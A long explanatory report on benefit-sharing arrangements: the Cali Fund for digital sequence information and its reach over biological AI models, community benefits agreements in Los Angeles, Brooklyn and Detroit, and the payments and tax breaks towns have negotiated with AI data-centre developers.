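The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year, and an analysis that the Convention requested in 2024 estimated $1 billion to $10 billion. Both figures assume that companies pay the fund's rates, so they don't forecast voluntary giving. Still, the fund has received far less than either figure. Even the Nagoya Protocol's contracts, which disappointed nearly everyone, brought in roughly $6 million a year.

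Payments from a few large companies could have raised the fund's income substantially. Dwyer applied the indicative rates to the 2024 accounts of Britain's two biggest drug makers and arrived at £41 million to £66 million a year for AstraZeneca and £31 million to £35 million for GSK. ICF, a consultancy, had told the British government that a compulsory 1 per cent levy on the profits of all large British companies that depend on digital sequence information (DSI) would raise nearly £64 million. The two drug makers alone would owe more than that, about £101 million, at 1 per cent of their worldwide profits. ICF probably counted only profits made in Britain. A fund that does not define "profits" could lose much of its income through this narrower count even if every company paid.

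### Why did companies hold back?

If AstraZeneca had paid £41 million in 2025, its scientists would have had the same access to the databases as before, and so would the scientists of competitors that paid nothing. The conservation it funded would also have benefited everyone. The fund's design offers only the certificate and some good publicity to counter this free-rider problem. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had, or was discussing, a law to encourage contributions.

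The prospect of good publicity has so far done little to persuade companies to pay. Siva Thambisetty, a law scholar at the London School of Economics, thought in 2025 that the first payment would be a coup for a company and interest its investors. But she also saw a collective action problem, and suspected that trade associations were discouraging companies from paying to avoid setting an unwelcome precedent. British officials had offered AstraZeneca the role of "frontrunner" in December 2024. The company said it was still assessing its position, and declined a meeting the following month.

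Companies also reasonably fear paying twice. Decision 16/2 leaves national laws intact and only invites countries to bring them into line with the fund. Brazil's law, for example, treats information of genetic origin as part of the country's genetic heritage. A cosmetics company that paid the Cali Fund and used sequences from a Brazilian plant could show Brazil its certificate, but Brazil has not promised to accept it. A company in a country that demands nothing for DSI gains no protection by paying.

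Drug makers explain the low receipts differently. Guilherme Cintra of their international federation told AFP that the level of participation reflected questions about the mechanism's design, not a lack of commitment to biodiversity. Cintra thinks the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. GSK told Dwyer that it supported the intent and was waiting to learn how the fund would fit with other international schemes. Before the Cali conference, it had told the British government by email that a payment based on revenue was disproportionate, and suggested that organisations using the databases pay a subscription tiered by their size. Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India said companies in general also want safeguards on how recipients spend the money.

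Some of the industry's objections are persuasive, since a charge on total revenue does fall on products made without DSI. But ICF compared a levy, a flat fee and a subscription, and found that a levy on profits would do the least harm to competition and innovation. The industry also complains of weak incentives that it helped to keep weak. Days before the Cali talks, the chief executive of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry urged the government to postpone the details or support a voluntary fund, which Japan and South Korea had proposed. In March 2025 the association stressed that companies must remain free to decide whether and how much to give. It then asked Britain to discourage national benefit-sharing laws, arguing that conflicting rules would weaken "already weak" incentives.

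Fear of setting a precedent is a better explanation for why the large companies paid nothing, because a major drug company that paid any amount would concede that it owes something. Uncertainty about the rate cannot explain it, since the fund is voluntary and a company that thinks 1 per cent is too high can give a tenth of that.

### What changed in Yerevan?

The Convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Decision 16/2 had left them to set final thresholds and rates and to adopt a formula for dividing the money. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts. The conference president had proposed a draft decision on the fund, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The adopted wording may differ in places, but the draft shows that negotiators were ready to settle very little.

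The president's draft left the rates unchanged and still only indicative. It passed the study on rates and company sizes to another body, and created a working group to develop the fund further and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. It also included a request for views on what "direct and indirect use" means, and on a charge tied to particular products and services, which would supplement or refine the charge on whole companies. Such a charge would address the drug makers' complaint but would bring back the problem of tracing.

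The draft let the fund's steering committee issue certificates each year for the time being. Meanwhile, the committee was to work out their legal effect, and governments were to report what they would have to do before their own law could recognise them. A company that paid in 2027 could therefore receive a certificate without knowing whether it would protect the company in Brazil. Only money paid in line with the mechanism would earn a certificate, and other donors would get a receipt.

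The draft also included an interim formula for paying out money before 2028 if the fund first reaches $150 million. The table shows how the formula would divide that amount.

| Recipients | How the money is divided | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and transition countries | Equally among them | $15 million |
| Developing and transition countries | More to countries with lower income per person | $7.5 million |
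| Developing and transition countries | By an index of biodiversity | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | Among countries by the same three rules | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Not specified | $7.5 million |

The interim formula does not use the origin of the sequences, one of the three criteria from 2024. The records have gaps, and wealthy countries have sequenced a great deal of their own wildlife, so a formula based on origin would send much of the money back to them.

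The $150 million condition is about 21,000 times what the fund had received. The fund was meant to pay for its own operation, but governments must cover the costs until companies pay. According to the draft, Germany, Norway, Britain and the European Union gave financial support, and Germany and South Africa hosted committee meetings. Those governments have almost certainly spent more on running the fund than companies have put into it. The closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity money from other sources and does not mention the Cali Fund.

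### When access depends on payment

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs an older scheme that does collect money. For decades national laboratories have sent flu viruses to a network under the WHO, which picks the strains for each season's vaccine and supplies viruses to manufacturers. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia objected that companies would sell such vaccines at prices its people could not afford. Because the network needed the samples, other governments had to negotiate.

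The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of May 2011. Manufacturers of flu vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network together pay $28 million a year, which was about half of what the network cost to run. The WHO spends most of it on helping poorer countries prepare and keeps part for responding to a pandemic. Separately, a vaccine company that wants a virus with pandemic potential must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO and reserving at least a tenth for sale at affordable prices.

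The companies owe the WHO $28 million a year, so in a little over two hours they owe as much as the Cali Fund received in twenty months. The Framework is not a treaty either, so legal form does not explain the difference. Flu vaccine companies depend on the network every season. They are also few enough that each can see whether the others have paid, and they agreed to divide a fixed total among themselves. GenBank users depend on the database just as much, but they can use it whether or not they pay into the Cali Fund.

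Sequence data is the Framework's weak point too. The contract covers physical viruses and the genetic material extracted from them, but does not clearly cover a sequence that a company finds online. In 2013, when H7N9 bird flu appeared in China, researchers at the drug company Novartis and their partners built a vaccine virus within days from sequences that Chinese scientists had posted, without needing a physical sample. As this becomes routine, companies will have less reason to sign the contract.

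The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, is meant to close this gap for all pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Its access and benefit-sharing system covers both samples and sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, at least half of that as a donation. They would also pay yearly contributions. But governments left the working rules to an annex, and the Agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, has adopted that annex. Negotiators were due to deliver a text for the Assembly of May 2026, but at the end of 2025 they still had major disagreements.

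The main dispute was over access to the databases. Many developing countries wanted users to register and accept standard contract terms before downloading a sequence, because the duty to share would otherwise depend on goodwill, as it does in the Cali Fund. Wealthier countries and many scientists feared delays. They could point to January 2020, when Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese researchers released the virus's genome. A simple registration form would not necessarily have slowed Moderna, but negotiating royalties might have. The developing countries' position is therefore stronger if users can accept standard terms with a click.

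### Biological AI models

The first AI systems to come under an international benefit-sharing scheme are models that learn from genetic and protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with the chip maker Nvidia and several universities in February 2025, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from more than 128,000 genomes and from mixed samples of microbes. ESM3, from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one, so no country can say that the protein came from its own jellyfish or coral.

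The Cali rules reach few developers of models like these, even though a fund looks like the natural solution when consent from each provider is out of the question. EvolutionaryScale raised $142 million in 2024, enough to pass the threshold for assets, but as a start-up with small sales and no profit it misses the other two, so the standard rate does not apply to it. The Arc Institute is a private non-profit, and it is unclear whether it counts among the public research institutions that the decision excuses. Nvidia exceeds every threshold, but it earns its money from chips, and whether helping to train Evo 2 makes it a user of DSI depends on the phrase that governments have yet to define. They have also never settled whether DSI includes protein sequences, on which ESM3 relies.

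Decision 16/2 gives model developers one duty besides paying. Operators of databases, tools and models that depend on DSI and make it publicly available should tell users that they may have to share some of any money they earn from the data. Operators should also ask for the country of origin where it is known. Model developers could easily tell users by adding a notice to the download page. Asking for the country of origin makes sense for a database, which receives new entries with labels attached. A trained model contains no list of countries, although its developer could publish one for the training set.

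TierraViva AI, the only AI company among the three contributors, gave $1,000. By October 2026, the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 had contributed nothing. Neither had Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company that offers its own protein models and was, according to Dwyer, the first company to signal that it would contribute.

Basecamp Research, a London company, has returned to using contracts. It collects samples under agreements with the countries concerned, promises them a share of revenue, and trains its models on the sequences, which it does not publish. The Cali Fund does not cover these sequences because they are private and under contract. Countries have leverage over Basecamp because it wants unsequenced organisms and has to ask before collecting them, but they have none over a developer that trains on sequences already in GenBank.

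## How do community benefits agreements work, and have developers kept them?

Like Basecamp, property developers need permission before they can start. A stadium or large housing scheme usually needs new zoning and environmental approval, and often public money. Opponents can object at a hearing or go to court at each stage, and local groups trade that leverage for written promises in a community benefits agreement (CBA).

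Developers have a mixed record of keeping these promises. In Los Angeles, the developer of the entertainment district around the Staples Center arena kept most of its promises, although they were weaker than they looked. At Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn, the developer missed a fixed deadline for 876 affordable flats, and the state chose not to collect the penalties.

### What each side gives up

In 2000 the owners of the Staples Center announced plans for hotels, flats, shops and theatres around the arena, amid some of the poorest parts of Los Angeles. More than twenty community organisations joined with labour unions and about 300 residents to bargain with the developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG). They threatened to sue under the California Environmental Quality Act, which lets outside groups challenge a government's study of a project's effects. Even a failed lawsuit can hurt a developer,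 which has to pay for its land and loans while the court decides.

AEG signed in May 2001. In return, the coalition's members promised to speak for the project at public hearings and gave up certain legal claims, including some under the environmental law. Three months later the city council approved the project, as Marantz (2015) recounts in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*

The unions had learned from the arena deal to get promises in writing. According to *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement* (Saito and Truong, 2014), the unions supported the arena because AEG had verbally agreed to pay living wages there. Once AEG had its city subsidies, it argued that the living-wage rules did not apply to it, and the unions had to negotiate again. A coalition that waits until after approval to negotiate has the same problem, because the developer no longer needs its support.

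The goals of a coalition's own members can also limit its leverage. The hotel workers' union expected the Los Angeles project to create many permanent union jobs and was wary of delaying it. Some residents wanted a complete rethink of the plan but didn't get one, and the developer accepted few of the coalition's environmental proposals.

### Who can go to court?

In a private agreement, the developer signs with a coalition, and the groups that signed can sue if the developer breaks the agreement, but they need money for lawyers and have to stay organised for years. In a public agreement, the developer signs with the city, which can sue and can sometimes also withhold permits or subsidies. Residents then depend on officials to act. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* warns that local political will may limit enforcement. The New York Yankees signed the 2006 agreement for their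 new stadium with four elected officials, so no residents' group was a party to it.

Advocates recommend putting the terms in both the coalition's own contract with the developer and the city's development agreement, as happened in Los Angeles. Coalition members there could sue under their contract, and the city also copied its terms into the development agreement with AEG.

A city can also pass an ordinance that requires negotiation for every project above a certain size, as Detroit has done. Residents then do not have to organise a campaign from scratch each time, and developers know what to expect. The ordinance does not by itself give residents a right to sue.

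State law may rule out some of these options. Tennessee bars local governments from requiring a CBA as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, and Texas prevents them from requiring or enforcing one. Residents' groups in those states may have to bargain with developers directly.

### How much can a city demand?

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires governments to compensate owners whose property they take. Courts also use it to limit what a city may demand in exchange for a building permit, but it does not bind private coalitions.

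The leading recent case is *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024). George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put a small prefabricated house on his land in California. The county took the figure from a general schedule and did not estimate how much traffic his house would cause. Under two earlier US Supreme Court decisions, *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), a permit condition must have an "essential nexus" with the problem the government is trying to solve and be roughly proportional to the project's effect on it. In *Sheetz*, the Court said it would be extortion for a planning commission to refuse a permit unless the owner hosts its annual holiday party in her backyard. California's courts had applied the test only to conditions that officials set case by case. The justices ruled unanimously that it also covers conditions set by a legislature.

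A city can therefore probably make an arena developer pay to widen roads that arena traffic will congest. It would have more trouble defending a permit condition that required the developer to fund college scholarships, and benefits of that kind are common in CBAs.

The Court did not decide how closely a fee schedule must fit each project. In July 2025 the California Court of Appeal upheld the fee that Sheetz had paid, holding that a county may use reasonable estimates for whole classes of building, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger (2025). Hodges (2026), who writes for the organisation that represented Sheetz, reports in *Sheetz after Sheetz* that California's Supreme Court then removed the ruling's value as precedent, and that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. More recently, a California trial court relied heavily on *Sheetz* when it struck down fees in the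 city of Patterson, according to Preiss and Trumbull (2026) in *Trial Court Delivers Post-Sheetz Wake-Up Call to Local Jurisdictions on Impact Fees*. That decision does not bind other courts either, so cities still do not know how precise a schedule must be.

Marantz notes that cities have broad discretion to ask developers for concessions in return for a direct subsidy. A developer who dislikes the terms can refuse the subsidy and still apply for a permit. An ordinance tied to tax breaks is therefore safer in court than one tied to permits.

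### Los Angeles: most promises kept, at a discount

| Promise in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes built | Developers supported enough homes to qualify, but more than half were dormitory units |
| 70% of jobs at a living wage (a goal, not a duty) | Reached by 2013; no reports for earlier years |
| 50% of job openings filled by local or low-income applicants (a goal, not a duty) | Hundreds hired; no project-wide reports found |
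| $1 million for parks and recreation | Paid, but one of the two facilities opened almost six years late |
| Up to $25,000 a year for five years towards residents' parking permits | AEG paid the permit fees for five years |

Saito and Truong conclude that AEG met its goals and exceeded its housing requirement. Its 224 luxury condominiums obliged it to support 45 affordable homes, and it received credit for 120. Marantz agrees that the developers technically met most of their obligations, but reaches a much less favorable view of them after considering how much they paid and what would have happened without the agreement.

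The contract required AEG to "develop or cause to be developed" the affordable homes, but did not say how much money it had to contribute. In 2005 the city and the developers revised their own agreement and capped the payment at $40,000 a home, with no adjustment for inflation. The coalition considered this far too little, but the contract's vague wording gave it weak grounds to sue. The developers ended up paying about $13.2 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of the 366 homes, which were built in five projects. Most of the rest came from public sources and from banks meeting their own legal obligations.

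The dormitory came from the same revision. Williams & Dame, which had bought part of the site from AEG, wanted credit for paying $8 million towards 200 units at a YWCA for people aged 16 to 24 in a job-training programme. The CBA gave priority to family housing, so the coalition's lawyer objected. The coalition dropped the objection after the developers agreed to support a community land trust, to which AEG and Williams & Dame each gave $200,000. Because of the recession, Williams & Dame never built its condominiums. The trust bought its first property, 48 flats, in 2012.

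To see what the CBA had added, Marantz looked at Metropolitan Lofts, a nearby block of 264 flats with no CBA. Its federal tax credits came with stricter income limits than the CBA's, so it reserved a larger share of its flats for very poor tenants. But it had no flats with three or four bedrooms, while some of the projects AEG supported had them. The CBA may have produced larger flats, but it probably did not make them available to poorer tenants. The $1 million for parks may not have been extra money, because the developers could count it against fees they owed the city. One of the coalition's lawyers didn't mind, since those fees tended to disappear into a city account.

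AEG filed its first living-wage report in 2014, thirteen years after signing, on the same day that Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for one. He never obtained the hiring reports. At the first job fair, about 200 applicants from the coalition queued with some 3,000 other people for 300 jobs, and very few of the 200 were hired. AEG then reserved special hours for the coalition's candidates, and the coalition had placed 338 workers by the end of 2007. About 3 per cent of the coalition's candidates failed background checks, compared with almost 40 per cent of the general public, and AEG no longer needed expensive job fairs. This gave AEG a business reason to continue, which may explain why hiring improved although the target was not binding.

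Many of the job rules have since lapsed. The hiring policy applied to each employer for five years after it opened, so the hotels that opened in 2010 were no longer bound by it by 2015. The affordable homes must stay affordable for at least 30 years, into the mid-2030s.

### Brooklyn: a deadline without a collector

The developer Forest City Ratner announced Atlantic Yards, a development with an arena and high-rise housing, in 2003. It sought a CBA itself and signed one in 2005 with eight community organisations. One was the housing advocacy group ACORN, whose negotiator regarded the Los Angeles agreement as the "gold standard". Like AEG, Forest City gave money to some of the groups on the other side of the agreement. It financed BUILD, a job-training organisation, and in 2008 gave ACORN a $500,000 grant and a $1 million loan. The agreement called for an independent compliance monitor, but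 Forest City never hired one.

The project was to include 2,250 affordable flats, but the firm deadline for them came from a settlement outside the CBA. In 2014 BrooklynSpeaks, a coalition that had not signed the CBA, threatened to sue over possible fair-housing violations. Gothamist's *Brooklyn leaders say NY can't suspend millions in affordable housing penalties* (2025) describes the resulting settlement. The developer had to finish the remaining flats by 31 May 2025 or pay Empire State Development, the state agency in charge of the project, $2,000 a month for each missing one.

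On that date the developers were 876 flats short, having delivered about 61 per cent of the total. The penalty came to $1.75 million a month. An agency executive had called the deadline "nonnegotiable" in 2019, but the agency also had a "right to refrain" from collecting, according to the blog Atlantic Yards Report (2025). Greenland USA, the Chinese-owned company that by then controlled the project, claimed "unavoidable delays" and threatened to sue. The state waived the first $5.25 million, according to Gothamist's *Why did NY waive $5.25M in Atlantic Yards fines?* (2025). BrooklynSpeaks protested, but Atlantic Yards Report doubted it could do anything about the decision.

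A third development team, Cirrus Workforce Housing and LCOR, then took over. The team agreed to pay $12 million in limited penalties, just under seven months' worth at the original rate, according to Briefly's *New Development Team Promises Atlantic Yards Progress, But Housing Penalties Called 'Insufficient'*. *ESD pitches $5B plan to complete Pacific Park* (Miller, 2026), which uses the project's new name, reports that by June 2026 the plan was a $5 billion project with more than 5,600 further homes, over 1,200 of them income-restricted. By September the state was starting its approval process, and the developers were asking for more subsidies. City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers Seek More Subsidies* (2026) reports that they want 2,382 more apartments than before, of which only 366, or 15 per cent, would be affordable. They promise to build lower-income homes early this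 time.

The delay has strengthened the developers' position since 2005, when a company needed permission to build on the site. The state now needs a company willing to finish the project, and heavy penalties might drive the new team away.

### Detroit: negotiation by law

In November 2016 Detroit's voters approved a community benefits ordinance covering projects worth at least $75 million that receive at least $1 million in tax abatements or city land. For each project, a nine-member Neighborhood Advisory Council negotiates with the developer. Under the original rules, residents elected only two of the nine members, and officials chose the rest. A rival proposal on the same ballot would have covered much smaller projects and required developers to sign binding contracts with community groups. It lost, so the council negotiates but is not a party to the contract. If a developer breaks a promise,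 the council can complain to a city enforcement committee.

Detroit's civil rights department publishes compliance reports on each project's commitments. These reports, which Los Angeles lacked, make missed promises much easier to spot. But Detroit offers the tax breaks that attract these developers, so it has some reason to be lenient. A list of kept promises also does not show which benefits the developer would have provided anyway. To address that problem in Los Angeles, Marantz had to find comparable projects and laws.

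### What the studies cover

No reliable compliance rate exists, because researchers have examined few agreements closely. Marantz cites an estimate that coalitions had negotiated between 17 and 50 self-described community benefits agreements in the United States by 2008. His study covers one agreement and draws on thirty interviews. Saito and Truong studied the same agreement and looked briefly at two in New York. RISEP, a research institute at Florida International University, compared the hiring and wage terms of five agreements but did not examine whether developers had kept them. A 2008 study of nine local-hiring programmes, which Saito and Truong cite, found that they may place only a handful of workers at first and many more over a decade.

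The Los Angeles agreement, the one researchers know best, was an unusually favourable case, so typical agreements have probably done worse. The coalition that negotiated it had experienced lawyers, union support and established non-profit builders, and the contract had nearly every feature that advocates recommend.

A project can also damage a neighbourhood even when the developer keeps its promises. In *Reframing Community Benefits Agreements*, Bhusal criticises researchers for largely ignoring how these projects change the areas around them. In Los Angeles, residents told the coalition that they no longer wanted to live near the arena because of the traffic, noise and vandalism, so the coalition put the affordable homes elsewhere.

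### Clauses that make promises enforceable

The most common advice is to set numeric targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* recommends replacing "good faith efforts" with measurable targets, such as 30 to 50 per cent of construction hours for workers from a defined area. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) warns that phrases such as "where feasible" make a contract harder to enforce. But targets have to cover everything the developer could economise on. The Los Angeles contract set the number of affordable homes but not how much the developers had to spend on them, so the developers saved money on the homes.

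Deadlines work best when the developer must meet them to get something it needs. Los Angeles originally refused to issue building permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until at least 40 affordable ones were complete. AEG's affordable homes were ready by 2008, three years before its condominiums. The parks money also had a deadline, but no permit depended on meeting it, and the recreation centre opened almost six years late.

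Community benefits agreements need a named monitor with lasting funding. AEG promised $100,000 to start the hiring programme but gave $82,000, which covered only a fraction of the staff time required. The World Resources Institute suggests regular audits by a university or a trusted non-profit organisation.

Developers can also guarantee payment in advance, either by putting money in an escrow account that a third party controls or through a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, secured payments from data-centre developers this way. The community can then be paid without first winning a lawsuit, and a developer that disputes the claim has to contest it. At Atlantic Yards, by contrast, the state would have had to collect each month's penalty from a company that was threatening to sue.

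Atlantic Yards had a precise penalty, but the agency could waive it, and the people waiting for the flats could not prevent the waiver. A stronger clause would make the penalty automatic or give the group that negotiated it the right to collect the money. It would also define which delays count as unavoidable.

An agreement's duties should also bind later owners, since large projects often change hands. AEG's agreement covered anyone who bought land from it, which is why Williams & Dame had to bargain over housing. Developers often set up a separate company for a single project, and that company may have few assets if something goes wrong. The World Resources Institute therefore recommends that the parent company sign too. The Los Angeles case also suggests adding a clause that bars the city and the developer from redefining a promise without the coalition's consent.

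### Extortion, unequal deals and slower building

Some critics describe CBAs as extortion by special-interest groups, and others as a bribe that developers pay for support. The extortion charge fits a group that would sue over anything until someone paid it, but not residents with a plausible legal claim, who are settling a dispute much as companies do. According to Saito and Truong, supporters reply that a CBA contributes to democracy if the coalition is broad, the talks are open and the contract is public. This answers the bribery charge well where those conditions hold, but the coalition at Atlantic Yards was not broad, since only eight organisations signed and the developer funded some of them. Even an honest coalition may not represent its neighbours.

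The criticism that CBAs are unequal is harder to answer. Saito and Truong find that CBAs arise where property markets are strong and local groups have political influence, so a poor neighbourhood without these may get nothing. Even a successful coalition may win little compared with what the developer receives. In 2005 the present value of the city's subsidies for the Los Angeles project was an estimated $82 million, while the developers paid about $14 million for housing and parks. One immigrant who knew the agreement said that the developer "gave us pebbles". Even leading CBA advocates think project-by-project bargaining is too costly in the long run and want general rules instead. Los Angeles and New York have since extended living-wage requirements to more publicly supported projects.

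Economists worry most about housing that developers never build. Every promise adds to the cost of a project, and a project that was barely profitable may not go ahead. The people who would have lived there take no part in the negotiations. A recent dispute near Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn shows the problem. In 2022 developers promised to make 35 per cent of the flats in two projects affordable. After interest rates rose, the non-profit groups overseeing the promise agreed to renegotiate it, according to City Limits' *How a 35% Affordable Housing Pledge in Brooklyn Was Torpedoed* (2026). The share fell to the standard 25 per cent, and the developer donated another lot for 46 affordable flats. In *Bait and switch?*, Engquist (2026) calls the outcome a win for housing, because the original deal was no longer viable and the three sites together still reach 35 per cent.

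Engquist is right that a coalition cannot force a company to build at a loss. But if developers can reopen a promise whenever costs rise, and residents cannot reopen it when profits rise, residents bear the risk of bad years without gaining from good ones. A contract could address this in advance by linking the number of affordable flats to interest rates or the project's profits.

The timing of a demand also affects how much building it prevents. A developer who knows the charge before buying land can offer less for it, so much of the cost falls on the landowner. A demand that arrives after the purchase comes out of the developer's profit and may stop the project. This favours a fixed charge that applies to everyone over separate negotiations. But since *Sheetz*, a city that attaches a fixed charge to building permits has had to show that the charge matches the harm the building does. A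 charge attached to subsidies mostly avoids this problem, but it does not reach developers who need no subsidy.

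## What have the towns that host AI data centres obtained?

Most developers of AI data centres receive a subsidy. *Before Breaking Ground*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, compares ten agreements between American local governments and data-centre developers. In six of them, the local government gives up tax revenue. In return, towns have obtained some limits on water and noise and promises of money, from about $16 million in St. Louis to about $79 million in Warrenton, Missouri. Frederick County, Maryland, turned down the largest offer, which was over $110 million.

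The AI industry has only recently begun to use community benefits agreements (CBAs) in any number. The World Resources Institute knows of no public agreement for a data centre before the one Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated in late 2025. Even officials with years of data-centre experience told the Federation they had learned about CBAs only in the previous six months.

These agreements are evidence about whether companies will pay towns for hosting their buildings, not about claims based on data. The company that pays is often not an AI developer. Lancaster's contract, for example, is with property companies whose first tenant, CoreWeave, rents computing power to others. Most of the committed payments are fixed or depend on floor space, so the town gets no more if the models running in the building turn out to be very profitable.

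### How the agreements came to light

Developers and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. The federation's staff began with blog posts from research institutes, which led them to towns such as Cedar Rapids and El Paso. They then searched local news for mentions of contracts and filed public records requests for the contracts they could not find. Most were public, but only Lancaster's was called a community benefit agreement, while others had names such as "development agreement" or "memorandum of agreement".

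The count of ten includes two unfinished agreements, as Frederick County's was a draft and St. Louis had not settled its final terms. The search also favoured towns already in the news, so it may have missed less publicised deals on worse terms.

### Payments and tax relief

The table gives the Federation's figures for all ten.

| Place | Promised to the community | Local tax relief for the developer |
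|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None |
| Frederick County, Maryland (rejected draft) | About $111 million | None |
| St. Louis, Missouri (not final) | About $16 million | None |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% of property tax for 20 years, about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75% to 100% of the tax on equipment for 25 years |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% of most equipment tax for 15 to 20 years |
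| El Paso, Texas | None listed | 80% of city property tax; about $110 million in the first phase, with the county's share |
| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year | All property tax on each new building for 15 years |
| DeKalb, Illinois | None listed | Half the city's electricity tax for 20 years |
| Pima County, Arizona | Projected sums, at the developer's discretion | None mentioned |

The totals partly reflect the size of the projects. St. Louis negotiated the smallest lump sum in the table but the best rate, $30 per square foot of data centre. Lancaster's $20 million comes to about $10 per square foot across the three planned buildings, and Frederick's offer comes to roughly $8, not counting a water system the developer would also have paid for.

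Some towns are in effect getting back part of their own tax. Festus gets its $45 million only if the developer receives tax relief on its equipment. In Warrenton, the city will take legal title to the servers and lease them back to the developer, which exempts them from the tax. The data centres create few jobs for the money involved. El Paso's goal is 50 full-time jobs, so the first phase of tax relief alone would cost about $2.2 million per job.

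### Did Cedar Rapids gain or lose?

Cedar Rapids expects its data-centre project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax, and will return an estimated $529 million of this to the developer. The developer will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project, or about $3.40 for every $100 of tax returned to it.

In the Federation's example of a fair exchange, a developer who saves $90 a year in tax for ten years should pay at least $900 into the fund. By that rule, Cedar Rapids should have asked for $529 million. But the rule assumes that the developer would have built there and paid the full tax without the tax break. If the developer would have gone elsewhere, the city would never have collected that money.

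| What happens | Public revenue from the project |
|---|---|
| The city grants the rebate and the developer builds | $1,000m − $529m + $18m = $489m |
| The city refuses and the developer builds anyway | $1,000m |
| The city refuses and the developer goes elsewhere | $0 |

The rebate cost the public $511 million if the developer would have come without it, and earned the public $489 million if not. Refusing the rebate would have been worth $1,000 million to the public if the developer came anyway and nothing if it did not, while granting it was worth $489 million either way. On average, the rebate therefore pays off only if the probability that the developer would have come anyway is below about 49 per cent. The community fund raises this threshold only slightly, from 47 per cent.

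Cedar Rapids must also design and build the public improvements that the project needs, and this cost lowers the threshold further. If these and other services cost $100 million, the rebate pays off only when *p* is below 43 per cent. The city will also return 75 per cent of a fee it collects through the electricity supplier. A smaller rebate might have been enough.

There is little evidence about *p*. One local official told the Federation that "incentives are necessary for data centers", but warned that a town that gives too much away loses its main reason for wanting one. Officials who have granted tax relief have an interest in believing it was necessary. Lancaster and St. Louis, however, attracted developers without local tax relief. Lancaster's developer may still have had help from the state, because Pennsylvania exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax if a company spends at least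 $75 million and creates 25 jobs. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that nobody has to declare what these exemptions cost. The governor's budget estimated $43 million for one year.

The Associated Press reported in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) that by October 2026 the largest technology companies were promising host towns that they would take fewer tax breaks. This suggests that at least some projects did not need the tax breaks, although companies may also have decided that the subsidies were losing them too much goodwill. The Federation advises governments to grant only tax relief that they can renegotiate after five years, because nobody yet knows how much the buildings will be worth. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, have gone further by requiring a public vote before the city offers a data-centre developer any tax incentive.

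### Lancaster: a secured payment and a modest water cap

Chirisa Technology Parks is developing two former printing-plant sites in Lancaster. The city had little leverage, because its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that data centres were already a permitted use on both. The draft text of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) states that the deal is unrelated to any permit. In return, the city agreed to exempt the eastern site from the zoning requirements for data centres that it was about to adopt, and to exempt the western site if the developer filed its plans within two years.

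The clause about permits may also reflect anti-bribery law, which makes it hard for local governments to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approval. Officials can still sign binding agreements about the harms a project may cause, such as its use of water (Spotlight PA, 2026). Developers elsewhere have preferred gifts, and Hoplamazian's *Want an Animal Shelter?* (2026) describes them as "spending their way into communities". In Hazle, another Pennsylvania town, a developer wrote to every household promising a $10,000 "grant" (TechSpot, *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000*, 2026). Daniel Metzger, a lawyer at Columbia University, told Spotlight PA that informal donations are not always legally enforceable.

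Lancaster's $20 million is much more secure than a gift. Half goes to an economic development fund at a local foundation and half to the city's clean-energy fund. Under the draft, the developer pays $10 million for each of the two eastern buildings, part when its construction loan starts to pay out and the rest when the building opens. The developer pays nothing for the western building, the largest of the three. Before the first loan pays out, the developer must give the city a letter of credit for the whole $20 million or, if the city accepts it, a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million.

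The agreement limits each site to 20,000 gallons of city water a day. The previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. But the cap probably restricts the developer little, because it had already announced that its cooling systems would use no municipal water, according to WITF (2025), the local public broadcaster. Anyone who uses more than 20,000 gallons a day without returning it to the river basin also needs separate approval from a regional commission. The cap is still worth having because it also binds later owners, and the city can check it on its own water meters.

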